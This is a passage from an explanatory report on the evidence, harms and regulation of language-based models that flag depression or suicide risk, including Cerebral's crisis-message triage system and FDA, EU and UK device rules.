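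The Hong Kong trial is the only one that both bodies counted. Stevermer and Cronk (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, explain that the USPSTF left out the other two because their patients were too unlike those of an ordinary practice. They add that in 13 of the 17 US trials, researchers screened everyone but sent the results only to the clinicians of one group. These trials tested whether giving clinicians the results helps patients, rather than whether screening does. Stevermer and Cronk consider this a minor change to the question; Stevermer was a USPSTF member at the time of writing. The changed question is more relevant to language-based models, because a program can analyse every patient's text in the background and the clinic only has to decide whether anyone sees the output.

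In an opposing editorial of the same title, Agarwal and Lang (2026) reply that trials of screening combined with better care show that better care works. They add that screening every adult with the PHQ-9 would produce more false alarms than correct flags, and that following up the false alarms takes clinicians' time from patients with a known illness. Lang chaired the Canadian working group.

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care makes a "strong" recommendation against screening, even though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Stevermer and Cronk interpret "strong" as high confidence that screening doesn't work, but the task force says it made the recommendation strong because screening would certainly use scarce resources and nobody has shown that it helps.

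The Canadians have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a flag helps by itself. The US trials support screening combined with organised care, and the USPSTF says that people who screen positive need further evaluation and, where appropriate, treatment. The American College of Preventive Medicine (2026) supports the US recommendation and asks all primary care practices to have systems for diagnosis, referral and treatment. A developer therefore can't cite the US position to support a program that only produces a score.

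Both positions could change, but neither task force has worked normally of late. Canada's government paused its task force in March 2025, though the depression guideline was far enough along to be published that October. The US recommendation dates from June 2023. HHS named eight new members to the USPSTF in September (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) reports that the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 in November and discussed a draft on depression during pregnancy and after birth. The UK's National Screening Committee doesn't recommend depression screening. The USPSTF considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk.

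### From past data to a trial with patients

Showing clinical utility usually takes several studies, because a trial is expensive and much cheaper studies can rule out a weak model first.

| Study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation on past data | Run the finished model on old records of new patients | Error rates and calibration in that group | Whether the model works on live data |
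| Silent running | Run it on live data without showing anyone the output | Number of alerts per day, technical faults, current accuracy | How staff and patients respond |
| Diagnostic accuracy study | Compare the output with an interview or other reference standard in the same people at about the same time | Sensitivity and specificity against a sound diagnosis | Whether flagged patients benefit |
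| Trial with patient outcomes | Randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the output | Effects on symptoms, attempts and harms | Whether the effect holds elsewhere |

The steps can overlap. For example, a team could study the model's accuracy during silent running by interviewing a random sample of patients. If the team interviews only the flagged patients, it can estimate positive predictive value but not sensitivity, because it won't know how many ill people the model missed.

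Four sets of guidelines cover most of this sequence. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on developing or testing a prediction model. Researchers should report where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well calibrated the model is. If they artificially raised the share of cases, they should also report whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards. PROBAST+AI helps readers of such papers judge whether the choice of participants, predictors, outcome or analysis could have biased the result, and whether the study's patients resemble their own.

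STARD-AI sets out what researchers should report in diagnostic accuracy studies, including how they recruited participants, which reference standard they used and whether the people applying it knew the model's output. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians use the output with real patients, which come between silent running and a large trial. Researchers should report who the users were, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and what errors or harms occurred.

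The three checklists make a study's weaknesses visible but don't remove them. A paper can satisfy every item even if nobody checked the unflagged patients, as long as it reports this.

The last step is often missing, partly because it requires a large sample. Suppose the invented clinic's four extra recoveries per 1,000 patients lower the share with depression six months later from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. A trial that randomised all patients would need about 87,000 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Randomising only the people the model flags, as DISCOVER did with those its questionnaire flagged, would reduce this to about 14,000 in each group. A trial could be much smaller if the response to a flag were more effective.

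### A crisis-message system in use

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, has taken a language-based model further into clinical use than most. Its patients can send chat messages to their care team, mostly about things like appointments and medication, but sometimes about suicidal thoughts. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that finds the messages about suicidal thoughts so that a specialist can respond sooner.

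The program first checks each message for any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". If it finds one, a simple statistical model uses the message's wording to estimate how likely the message is to indicate a crisis. Every ten minutes, the system posts the likely crisis messages to the crisis team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with links to the patients' records. A specialist reads each message and marks the alert as appropriate or inappropriate. Staff read the other messages as before.

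To choose the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion they settled on 20. In a well-calibrated model, this means flagging any message with at least a 1 in 21 (4.8 percent) chance of being a crisis. The threshold that worked best on the training data was 1 percent.

The team tested the system on past messages and then on every message patients sent in October 2022.

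| | Past messages | Live messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | about 0.5% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

On past data, the system flagged nearly nine in ten harmless messages, which made it look almost useless. Cases made up a smaller share of live messages, which would normally lower the positive predictive value, but it almost doubled. The past messages were unusually hard to classify because they all contained one of the listed phrases, and many came from patients who would report a crisis within a week. Most live messages were more like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

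Swaminathan and colleagues also attribute part of the change in AUC to the lower share of crises. They randomly removed harmless live messages until crises were as common as in the past data, and the AUC fell to 0.82. This drop is odd, because removing harmless messages at random shouldn't change the AUC much. The difference in difficulty is a more convincing explanation.

The live specificity appears to cover only the 9,795 messages that contained a listed phrase. Across all messages, specificity was about 99.7 percent. By the published figures, the system raised about 25 alerts a day, about nine of them false. If specificity had been 97 percent across all messages, staff would have received about 100 false alarms a day.

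### Why this test is more informative than most

The team trained the model on messages from Cerebral's own patients, so it was used on the same platform, with similar people writing in similar ways. The test on past messages was an internal validation, because the team randomly split one collection into training and test sets. It split the collection by message rather than by patient, so some patients may have appeared in both sets. The live test was stricter because it used messages from a later period. However, the team retrained the model on all its labelled messages before the live test, so the live model differed slightly from the one tested earlier. Another company would have to run its own tests.

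The labels also matched the decision that staff had to make. Crisis specialists trained three people to judge whether a message needed a specialist's attention, and the specialists settled disagreements and doubtful cases. All three labellers agreed on 93 percent of a sample of 300 messages. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted as crises, because a specialist would want to see them. Words like "suicidal" would be a shortcut in a model meant to detect hidden depression, but this system is supposed to find them. Relying on such words also makes the task much easier. No version of this system would find a patient in danger who only asks to move an appointment, and that patient doesn't count as a missed case.

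Finally, specialists were ready to respond. They usually reviewed an alert within about a minute, and the daily median time from message to review was between 8 and 13 minutes, compared with an average response time of over nine hours before the system. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a few messages left overnight can raise an average far more than a median. The company may also have changed its staffing. But the drop is so large that the system probably caused most of it. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a smaller improvement at Crisis Text Line, a text-based helpline, where a model reduced the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

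The reported sensitivity is uncertain because the team assumed that an unflagged message was harmless unless staff later reported it as a crisis. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages was a crisis that nobody reported, sensitivity would fall to about 81 percent. The published numbers are also inconsistent. One table lists 28 crisis messages that contained none of the 275 phrases, but the team's review of missed cases mentions only four. Counting all 28 would lower the sensitivity to about 93 percent. Specialists could settle this by reading a random sample of a few thousand unflagged messages without knowing how the system had classified them.

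In Cerebral's study, the alerts brought messages to specialists' attention hours earlier, and the specialists reviewed them. The study didn't measure whether patients made fewer suicide attempts or needed less emergency care, and it had no control group. Faster replies probably help people in crisis, so many clinics might reasonably use such a system without waiting for a trial, though they would still have reason to record patients' outcomes.

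### How acting on a flag can do harm

False alarms can lead to a wrong diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. All participants in DISCOVER had screened positive for depression, but trained interviewers found no major depression in 37 percent of those they reached. Sikorski and colleagues found that about one in nine of these people received a diagnosis of depression or burnout within six months, and about one in five started psychotherapy or medication. Some may have needed treatment for another condition, such as anxiety. The rates were similar with and without feedback, so the feedback didn't seem to cause these diagnoses or treatments. But it also didn't lead more people who were depressed to seek help. A tool that prompted more people to seek help would probably also lead to more unnecessary treatment.

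Feedback may also have affected suicidal thoughts. After one month, these had become more frequent in 12.3 percent of people who received standard feedback, 8.1 percent of those who received tailored feedback, and 6.4 percent of those who received none. By six months there was no clear difference between the groups. The researchers made 16 such comparisons without correcting for their number. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at least one would look this strong. The evidence is too weak to justify rejecting automated feedback, but any company that sends people a depression score should monitor for this effect.

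The help offered after a flag can also cause harm. The USPSTF describes a trial of 18,882 adults whose PHQ-9 answers suggested a raised risk of suicide. An online course in coping skills increased the rate of suicide attempts by 29 percent compared with usual care, and a care management programme made no clear difference. Developers often assume that a low-cost response, such as a link to an online course, can't hurt anyone. This trial is a strong reason to test that assumption.

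Much less is known about people whom a tool wrongly fails to flag. They may take the result as proof that they are well, or a clinician may stop asking about symptoms. DISCOVER randomised only people who screened positive, so it can't show what happens to those the screen missed. At Cerebral, the risk was limited because staff still read every message. It would grow if managers cut back on that reading because of the tool's high sensitivity, so a clinic should track how long unflagged crisis messages wait for a reply.

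Even a correct label can be unwelcome. Sikorski and colleagues cite interviews in which some users of online tests felt shocked or discouraged by their results. In their own trial, at most 3 percent of any group became clearly more worried or upset about their symptoms, and feedback had no measurable effect on this. They didn't measure stigma or what happens when an employer or insurer learns of the result.

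Staff who get too many alerts may stop reading them carefully. Nine false alarms a day seems manageable for a crisis team, but the number grows as more patients are monitored. The study covered only one month, too short to show whether specialists' attention declines over time.

None of these studies measured whether patients write less openly once they know a program reads their messages. This risk is probably greatest when an online platform scans posts people wrote for their friends, but it exists in a clinic too, especially if patients expect a mention of suicide to bring the police. A clinic could check by telling some patients about the program earlier than others and comparing how often each group mentions suicidal thoughts. If the patients who were told earlier mentioned them less, the program might look more accurate while finding fewer people in danger.

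### When an imperfect tool is better than no assessment

Supporters of these models often argue that even a mediocre tool must be an improvement, because most people with a mental disorder get no assessment. Swaminathan and colleagues argue similarly that providers must use technology because demand for care far exceeds supply.

DISCOVER's participants didn't benefit from learning their result, even though they had no current diagnosis or treatment for depression, the tool was reasonably accurate, and German health insurance covers treatment.

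The argument is stronger for Cerebral. The company already had specialists responding to patients, and the system changed only the order in which they saw messages. A false alarm took up a little of a specialist's time, and patients the system missed stayed in the normal queue. A similar tool is likely to help wherever staff will respond to the alerts, the response is known to be safe, and unflagged patients still get the care they would have had without the tool. It is harder to defend a tool that replaces an existing assessment, or one that raises alerts for a clinic with a six-month waiting list.

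"No assessment" is often the wrong comparison for a model, since a clinic could usually use the PHQ-9. The fairest test would randomly assign clinics to three groups. The first would continue with usual care. The second would offer extra assessments and treatment to patients selected using the model, and the third would offer the same amount of extra care to patients selected using the PHQ-9. If patients in the second group did better than those in the first, the programme as a whole would have worked. Only comparing the second and third groups could show whether the model added anything, because they would differ only in how patients were selected.

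Researchers have already run three-group trials in this field. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* describes one, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, in which the screening result went to nobody, to the doctor alone, or to both doctor and patient. A trial of a language-based model could use the same design to find out who needs to see its output.

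## When a model becomes a medical device

The sixth premise is that the law permits the use. Much depends on whether the model counts as a medical device. That is determined mainly by its intended use, meaning the purpose for which its maker offers it, and much less by its algorithm or accuracy. A model that a company sells to diagnose depression is a device even if its AUC is only 0.60. Describing a model in a journal does not by itself make it a device, however accurate it is.

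### Intended use in US law

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The statutory definition, reprinted in the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), covers any product intended "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for their treatment or prevention. For mental health products, the FDA counts as a diagnostic any device intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis, even if the output is called a "risk score".

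A disclaimer alone doesn't keep a product from being a medical device, because the FDA can infer intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. If a company writes "not for diagnosis" in an app's terms of use but promises in its advertisements that the app will catch depression early, and shows an estimated PHQ-9 score on the home screen, the FDA would have good grounds to treat the app as a device.

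Some devices never go through review because the FDA has announced that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules for certain low-risk functions, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave an example of each level of oversight. An app with daily tips for reducing stress is not a device. An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety may be a device, but it falls under enforcement discretion. A program that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder alongside a clinician's treatment gets full oversight.

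The FDA also exercises discretion over programs that take a checklist of symptoms and return a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to see a professional. A depression classifier does something similar, except that the people whose posts it analyses usually don't know what the result is based on, as they would if they had ticked "poor sleep" on a checklist. The FDA's list of programs treated this way isn't exhaustive, so a developer could argue that a classifier deserves the same treatment, but nothing on the list covers inference from ordinary writing.

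By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that don't use AI. MedTech Dive reports that the number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,500 by September 2026, but still included none based on generative AI.

### The wellness exemption

US law excludes software from the device definition if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to any disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the FDA revised on January 6, explains how the agency applies this exclusion and a wider policy on low-risk products. A company may claim that its product helps people relax, manage stress or sleep better, but it may mention a disease only in a limited way. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which,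 as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". A claim to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

The product must also be low-risk, but the FDA looks mostly at physical dangers, such as whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology like a laser that could hurt someone without specific controls. In an example about fitness tracking, the FDA recognises inaccuracy as a risk but accepts it because the company makes no claim about disease. An app could therefore give people poor estimates of their stress for years without anyone checking their accuracy. The FDA notes that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

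It is less clear what such an app may tell a user who seems unwell. The guidance allows the app to notify the user that a professional evaluation may be helpful, provided it doesn't name a condition, call the result abnormal, use a clinical threshold or give ongoing alerts to manage a disease. The app could probably say "Your entries have sounded low this month, and talking to a professional may help", but it could not say "Your entries suggest moderate depression". However, the FDA wrote this passage about products that estimate physical values such as blood pressure, not products that infer mood from text.

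The same passage rules out any product whose labelling or interface refers to a specific disease. If that applied to every wellness product, it would rule out the FDA's own anxiety example. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns of new ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice. Public commenters might have caught some of them, but the FDA didn't ask for comments before issuing the revision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size.

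### The exemption for decision support

A second exemption covers software that supports health professionals, if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these in detail. The table applies the conditions to a model that reads a patient's social media posts and flags depression for a doctor.

| Condition | Does the depression flag meet it? |
|---|---|
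| The software does not analyse medical images or signals | Probably, if it uses only written text |
| It works with medical information | Doubtful |
| It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Probably not |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation | Only if the developer designs for this |

The first condition distinguishes speech from writing. The FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of someone coughing or reciting sentences. A model that detects depression from a patient's voice would probably be a device for the same reason, even if a model that analysed only the transcript would not be.

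The second condition is harder to meet with social media posts. The FDA interprets medical information about a patient as the kind of information used in clinical care, and accepted sources such as guidelines or peer-reviewed literature must support its relevance. PHQ-9 answers and psychiatric notes clearly qualify. A developer would struggle to show that a person's use of "I" and "me" does, which was associated with depression in White Facebook users but not in Black ones.

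A single flag also conflicts with the third condition, because the FDA regards a specific diagnostic output as more than support. But in January 2026 it announced enforcement discretion for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A depression risk score based on a patient's medical record might qualify by analogy, but one based on posts might still fail the second condition.

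The discretion doesn't extend to emergencies. If the cardiovascular program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. At the FDA's town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff explained that the FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning and may just trust the program. The FDA also lists software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Cerebral's crisis-message system looks similar, although a company could argue that such a system only sorts messages so that staff read the urgent ones first.

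The FDA applies the fourth condition strictly even when the decision isn't urgent. One of its examples is a program that ranks authorised depression treatments for a doctor, using published studies and the patient's record. The program is a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or show which of them best match the patient. For a depression flag, the FDA would expect the doctor to see what data the model used, how the developer built and tested the model, and what data was missing for this patient. A model that shows the relevant posts and symptoms, as some newer ones do, has a better chance of meeting the condition than one that returns only a number.

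The exemption applies only when the user is a health professional. If the same program gives its recommendation to the patient or a relative, the FDA considers it a device, though the agency may still choose not to enforce its device rules under another policy.

### European rules

Whether software counts as a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends first on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. The regulation's list of medical purposes includes prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and monitoring, so a company can't avoid the rules by predicting a future episode instead of diagnosing a present one. Software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device.

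Rule 11 of the Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa, the second-lowest class, or higher. The class is IIb if a decision based on the software could seriously worsen someone's health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that they meet the rules. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the product. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support, so a depression flag for doctors would need this check. A tool that ranks patients by suicide risk could be in class IIb or III. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation, including Rule 11, that may lower the class of some software.

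The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classifies as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's check. Under the present Rule 11, that would include the depression flag. Developers of high-risk AI must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. It lists systems for triaging emergency patients separately, and applied the duties to them from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the dates to August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for triage systems. Parliament and the member states supported the new dates in the spring of 2026, so developers have reason to plan for them, but they should check the text in force.

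Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer who ran a depression classifier over staff emails would probably not break the ban, but would face obstacles under data protection law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the model is a medical device. It gives special protection to data about a person's health, including mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can extend to data that reveal sensitive information only through inference. A prediction that a named user is depressed is therefore very likely health data, even if it is wrong and none of the posts it was based on mention health. Anyone making such a prediction needs a specific legal ground,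 such as the person's explicit consent or the conditions for scientific research. The GDPR also makes an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. This may cover a public post about a diagnosis, but it doesn't cover depression inferred from posts about other subjects.

### The UK's guidance

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, software counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a mental health condition, and enough functionality. A program that only stores entries or displays fixed information usually doesn't have enough. A classifier that estimates depression from text easily would, so its status depends on its purpose.

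Being classed as a medical device has milder consequences in Great Britain than in the EU. The British rules still derive from an older EU directive, which puts much software in class I. The government plans to move many of these products into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current Regulation. British data protection law treats health data much as the GDPR does.

### One classifier offered in five ways

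Each entry concerns the same hypothetical program, which estimates from posts whether the writer is depressed, with the same code and error rates. No regulator appears to have ruled on a product exactly like this, so the entries are predictions based on the rules.

| How someone offers it | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described in a research paper | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
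| Used for regional statistics | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Sold as a mood diary | Wellness product, if it avoids disease claims | Wellbeing software, on the same condition | Probably not a device, on the same condition |
| Used by a platform to show crisis resources | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Sold to doctors to flag depression | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, possibly only class I |

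A model that is only described in a research paper is most clearly not a medical device, because nobody offers it for use on patients. If the researchers start using its output to decide how to treat participants, the rules for clinical studies of devices may apply. The model's status is less clear if they publish the code with a note that clinics could use it for screening. The GDPR covers the study from the start if it includes identifiable people in the EU.

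A health ministry tracking whether depression is rising in a region doesn't diagnose anyone, so its program is not a medical device. But the program must classify individual users to count them, and in Europe each classification is probably health data. The ministry could reduce the problem by deleting individual results immediately, though it would still need a legal basis for producing them.

The company behind the mood diary can show users a chart labelled "mood" and stay within the wellness rules. If it relabels the chart "depression risk", the diary has a medical purpose in all three places, even though its predictions are the same. A diary that never mentions depression but sends a user's chart to their therapist every week is harder to classify. Its design suggests that the company intends it for monitoring patients, whatever the label.

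The platform is the most difficult case. A company that shows a helpline number to users who seem suicidal could be said to intend to prevent harm from a medical condition, and the FDA regards software that gives patients recommendations about prevention as a device. But the message could also be seen as a safety notice, like a helpline sign on a bridge. The FDA directs enforcement at uses with a higher potential for harm, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), so it has little practical reason to decide. A platform that also sent the police would be harder to treat as low-risk. In Europe, the company's first problem would probably be data protection, since few users have explicitly agreed to have their posts checked for suicidal thoughts.

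Selling the program to doctors makes it a medical device in the EU and the UK, and almost certainly in the US. This is the only one of the five offers for which a regulator would routinely ask for evidence that the predictions are right, and in Great Britain the regulator might not ask before the product goes on sale.

### Systems that never went through device review

Several organisations have already used programs like this on large numbers of people without going through device review. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched Samaritans Radar. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The program scanned the tweets of the people they followed without asking or notifying them. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could sign up and learn when a victim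 was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the service within about ten days and later closed it permanently.

The charity doesn't appear to have published a test of how often the alerts were right or whether anyone got help because of them. The objections that ended the service concerned privacy and consent, so even a very accurate program would have faced them.

In 2017, Facebook began using AI to find posts about suicide. It trained the program on posts that users had reported, and the program also used comments such as "Are you ok?". Staff reviewed the posts it flagged and could show the user support options or contact emergency services. Facebook did not use the program in the EU. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

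That figure doesn't show how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many people the program missed, or what happened after the visit. The company could have published the same number if half of the visits had been mistakes. A police visit can harm someone who isn't suicidal, so the positive predictive value is perhaps the most needed of the missing figures.

AI chat companies now detect distress on a larger scale. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it had announced that month. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians on how the model should respond. In a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rated 91 percent of the new model's responses as appropriate, up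 from 77 percent for the previous version. It also introduced parental controls that can notify parents if its systems and reviewers detect that a teenager may be in acute distress. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations with its model Claude and shows a banner with crisis resources.

These companies have published more than Facebook or Samaritans did, but the percentages measure how well the model replies once a conversation is about suicide, not how many users in danger the detectors miss or how many alerts are false. At a prevalence of 0.15 percent, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would be correct for only 12 percent of the users it flagged. That is probably acceptable for showing a banner but much less so for messaging a parent, which is why human review matters before such a message is sent.

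MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. For products that do, one route is the agency's TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data on real patients without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

### State laws on detecting mental states

Some US states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Illinois was the first to regulate language-based assessment directly. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, a licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The ban on detection has no exception for accurate tools or consenting clients, so a psychologist in Chicago who ran a depression classifier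 over a client's messages would seem to break the law, even if the FDA had authorised the program.

The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a family doctor could apparently use the program. The law also allows therapists to use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, for some support tasks when sessions are recorded or transcribed. It is unclear whether a symptom summary counts as permitted support or forbidden detection.

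Other states require chatbot companies to do what Illinois forbids therapists to do. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to have a way of detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for suicidal ideation, and they will later have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These laws don't set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of false alarms, so a company could comply with a program that searches for a few phrases, much as Samaritans Radar did.

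The laws are consistent in that Illinois protects the professional's judgement and the other two protect users who have no professional. But a companion app could check a person's messages for suicidal thoughts while their own therapist did not. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android*, which reviews 116 public comments on AI mental health devices, notes that clinicians' groups have asked the FDA to prevent a patchwork of state rules. President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy in December 2025, but the firm considered it too soon to know whether the order would override state laws.

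### Whether to close the gap

Critics argue that the present rules leave some of the riskiest inferences without any review. Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The critics have good reason to look past marketing, because a user in crisis is in the same danger whether the company calls its product a therapist or an assistant. According to research presented to the FDA's advisory committee, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health.

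Many public commenters said that a system that talks with people about depression should reliably recognise suicidal thoughts, and that it may add new risks if it has no tested way to bring in a human. Lawyers at Arnall Golden Gregory warn that higher-risk tools may operate without proper oversight if the boundaries between wellness and clinical functions are unclear.

The opposing concern is that device rules would stop companies from offering simple help. Some members of the FDA's committee thought AI tools could widen access where clinicians are scarce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but the concern has some merit. A platform that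 had to complete a device review before showing a helpline number might well decide not to show one.

Both sides tend to overlook how the rules affect the products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The easiest way for the maker of a mood diary to stay outside that space is to keep its claims vague. A company that tests its program against clinical interviews and tells users how likely they are to have depression becomes a device maker. A competitor can avoid review by selling an untested "mood score", which users may well interpret the same way.

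The FDA has started to consider rules that depend more on what a product does. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper would rate risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting fully on its own, and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A helpline banner would rank low on independence, and a system that called the police without human review would rank at the top of both scales.

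That fits the evidence on false alarms better than a rule based on wording, but it would apply only to products that are already devices. The Chamber supports the two scales and insists on this limit. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also states that it changes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

A disclosure requirement could cover much of the gap without a full device review. Legislators could require any company that screens its users' messages for mental illness or suicide risk to publish its system's sensitivity and positive predictive value, and to explain what it does with each alert. Companies could still easily offer a helpline banner, but a company that sends police to people's homes would have to disclose how often its alerts are correct.

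## What evidence regulators ask for

A company that wants to sell a depression classifier to doctors in the US will probably have to show the FDA that the classifier works. The agency hasn't published which studies it wants for such a product. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices was still on its "under construction" list. For now, developers have to infer the requirements from what FDA staff have said in public and the devices the agency has authorised.

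### A study that matches the product

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Jay Gupta, an assistant director in the FDA's device centre, explained how his team evaluates diagnostic devices. The study has to fit the proposed intended use, so the same classifier needs different evidence for different uses. If it measures how severe symptoms are, the company has to show that its scores are accurate and stable across repeated measurements. If it tracks symptoms, the company may need data on the same patients over time, showing that it reliably detects clinically meaningful changes. If it aids diagnosis, there is the question of how a clinician will combine its output with everything else known about the patient.

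Few of the studies described so far would pass this test, even if their models scored well. For example, a model that separates depressed Reddit users from random ones has been tested on a task that no clinic needs to do.

Gupta also asked developers to define an appropriate method of determining "clinical truth", the FDA's term for the reference standard. For depression, a structured interview such as the SCID is the obvious candidate. Developers should also know how clinicians make the same assessment now, because the value of a new method depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Developers of a depression classifier would therefore have to justify using it alongside the PHQ-9.

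The FDA may require a plan for managing a product's performance once it is on sale, and manufacturers must report certain harms and malfunctions. In a separate request for comments that autumn, the agency explained why testing before release isn't enough. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* summarises the agency's view that retrospective tests and static benchmarks give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing environment.

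Most new mental health diagnostics would probably enter through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for low-to-moderate-risk devices with no authorised predecessor. The FDA then writes "special controls" for the new type of device, which later products of the same type must also meet. The first company to succeed therefore does much to define the evidence its competitors will need.

### The committee's advice on diagnosis without a clinician

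The committee members discussed a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to treat an adult's depression. The FDA then asked how their advice would change if the company sold it without a prescription and let it diagnose and treat people who had never seen a clinician about their symptoms.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members thought that having AI make diagnoses would add substantial risk. An accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they didn't think AI could do this reliably. They wanted high agreement with clinicians, extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the device to stop or call for human help when it was uncertain. They wanted even stronger evidence for a version that diagnosed several conditions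 related to sadness.

Models have improved a great deal since that meeting, so the committee's view of what AI can do may already be out of date. But part of its objection applies however good the model is, because members also wanted patients checked for metabolic conditions and substance use, which can cause psychiatric symptoms. An underactive thyroid, for example, can look like depression, and diagnosing it takes a blood test. A program that has only a person's writing could at best suggest the test.

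The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds nonbinding advice on study design for a therapy device. Participants should resemble patients in real-world settings, and the analysis should consider false negatives. Trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. Committee members also wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials. The points on participants and false negatives apply just as well to a classifier.

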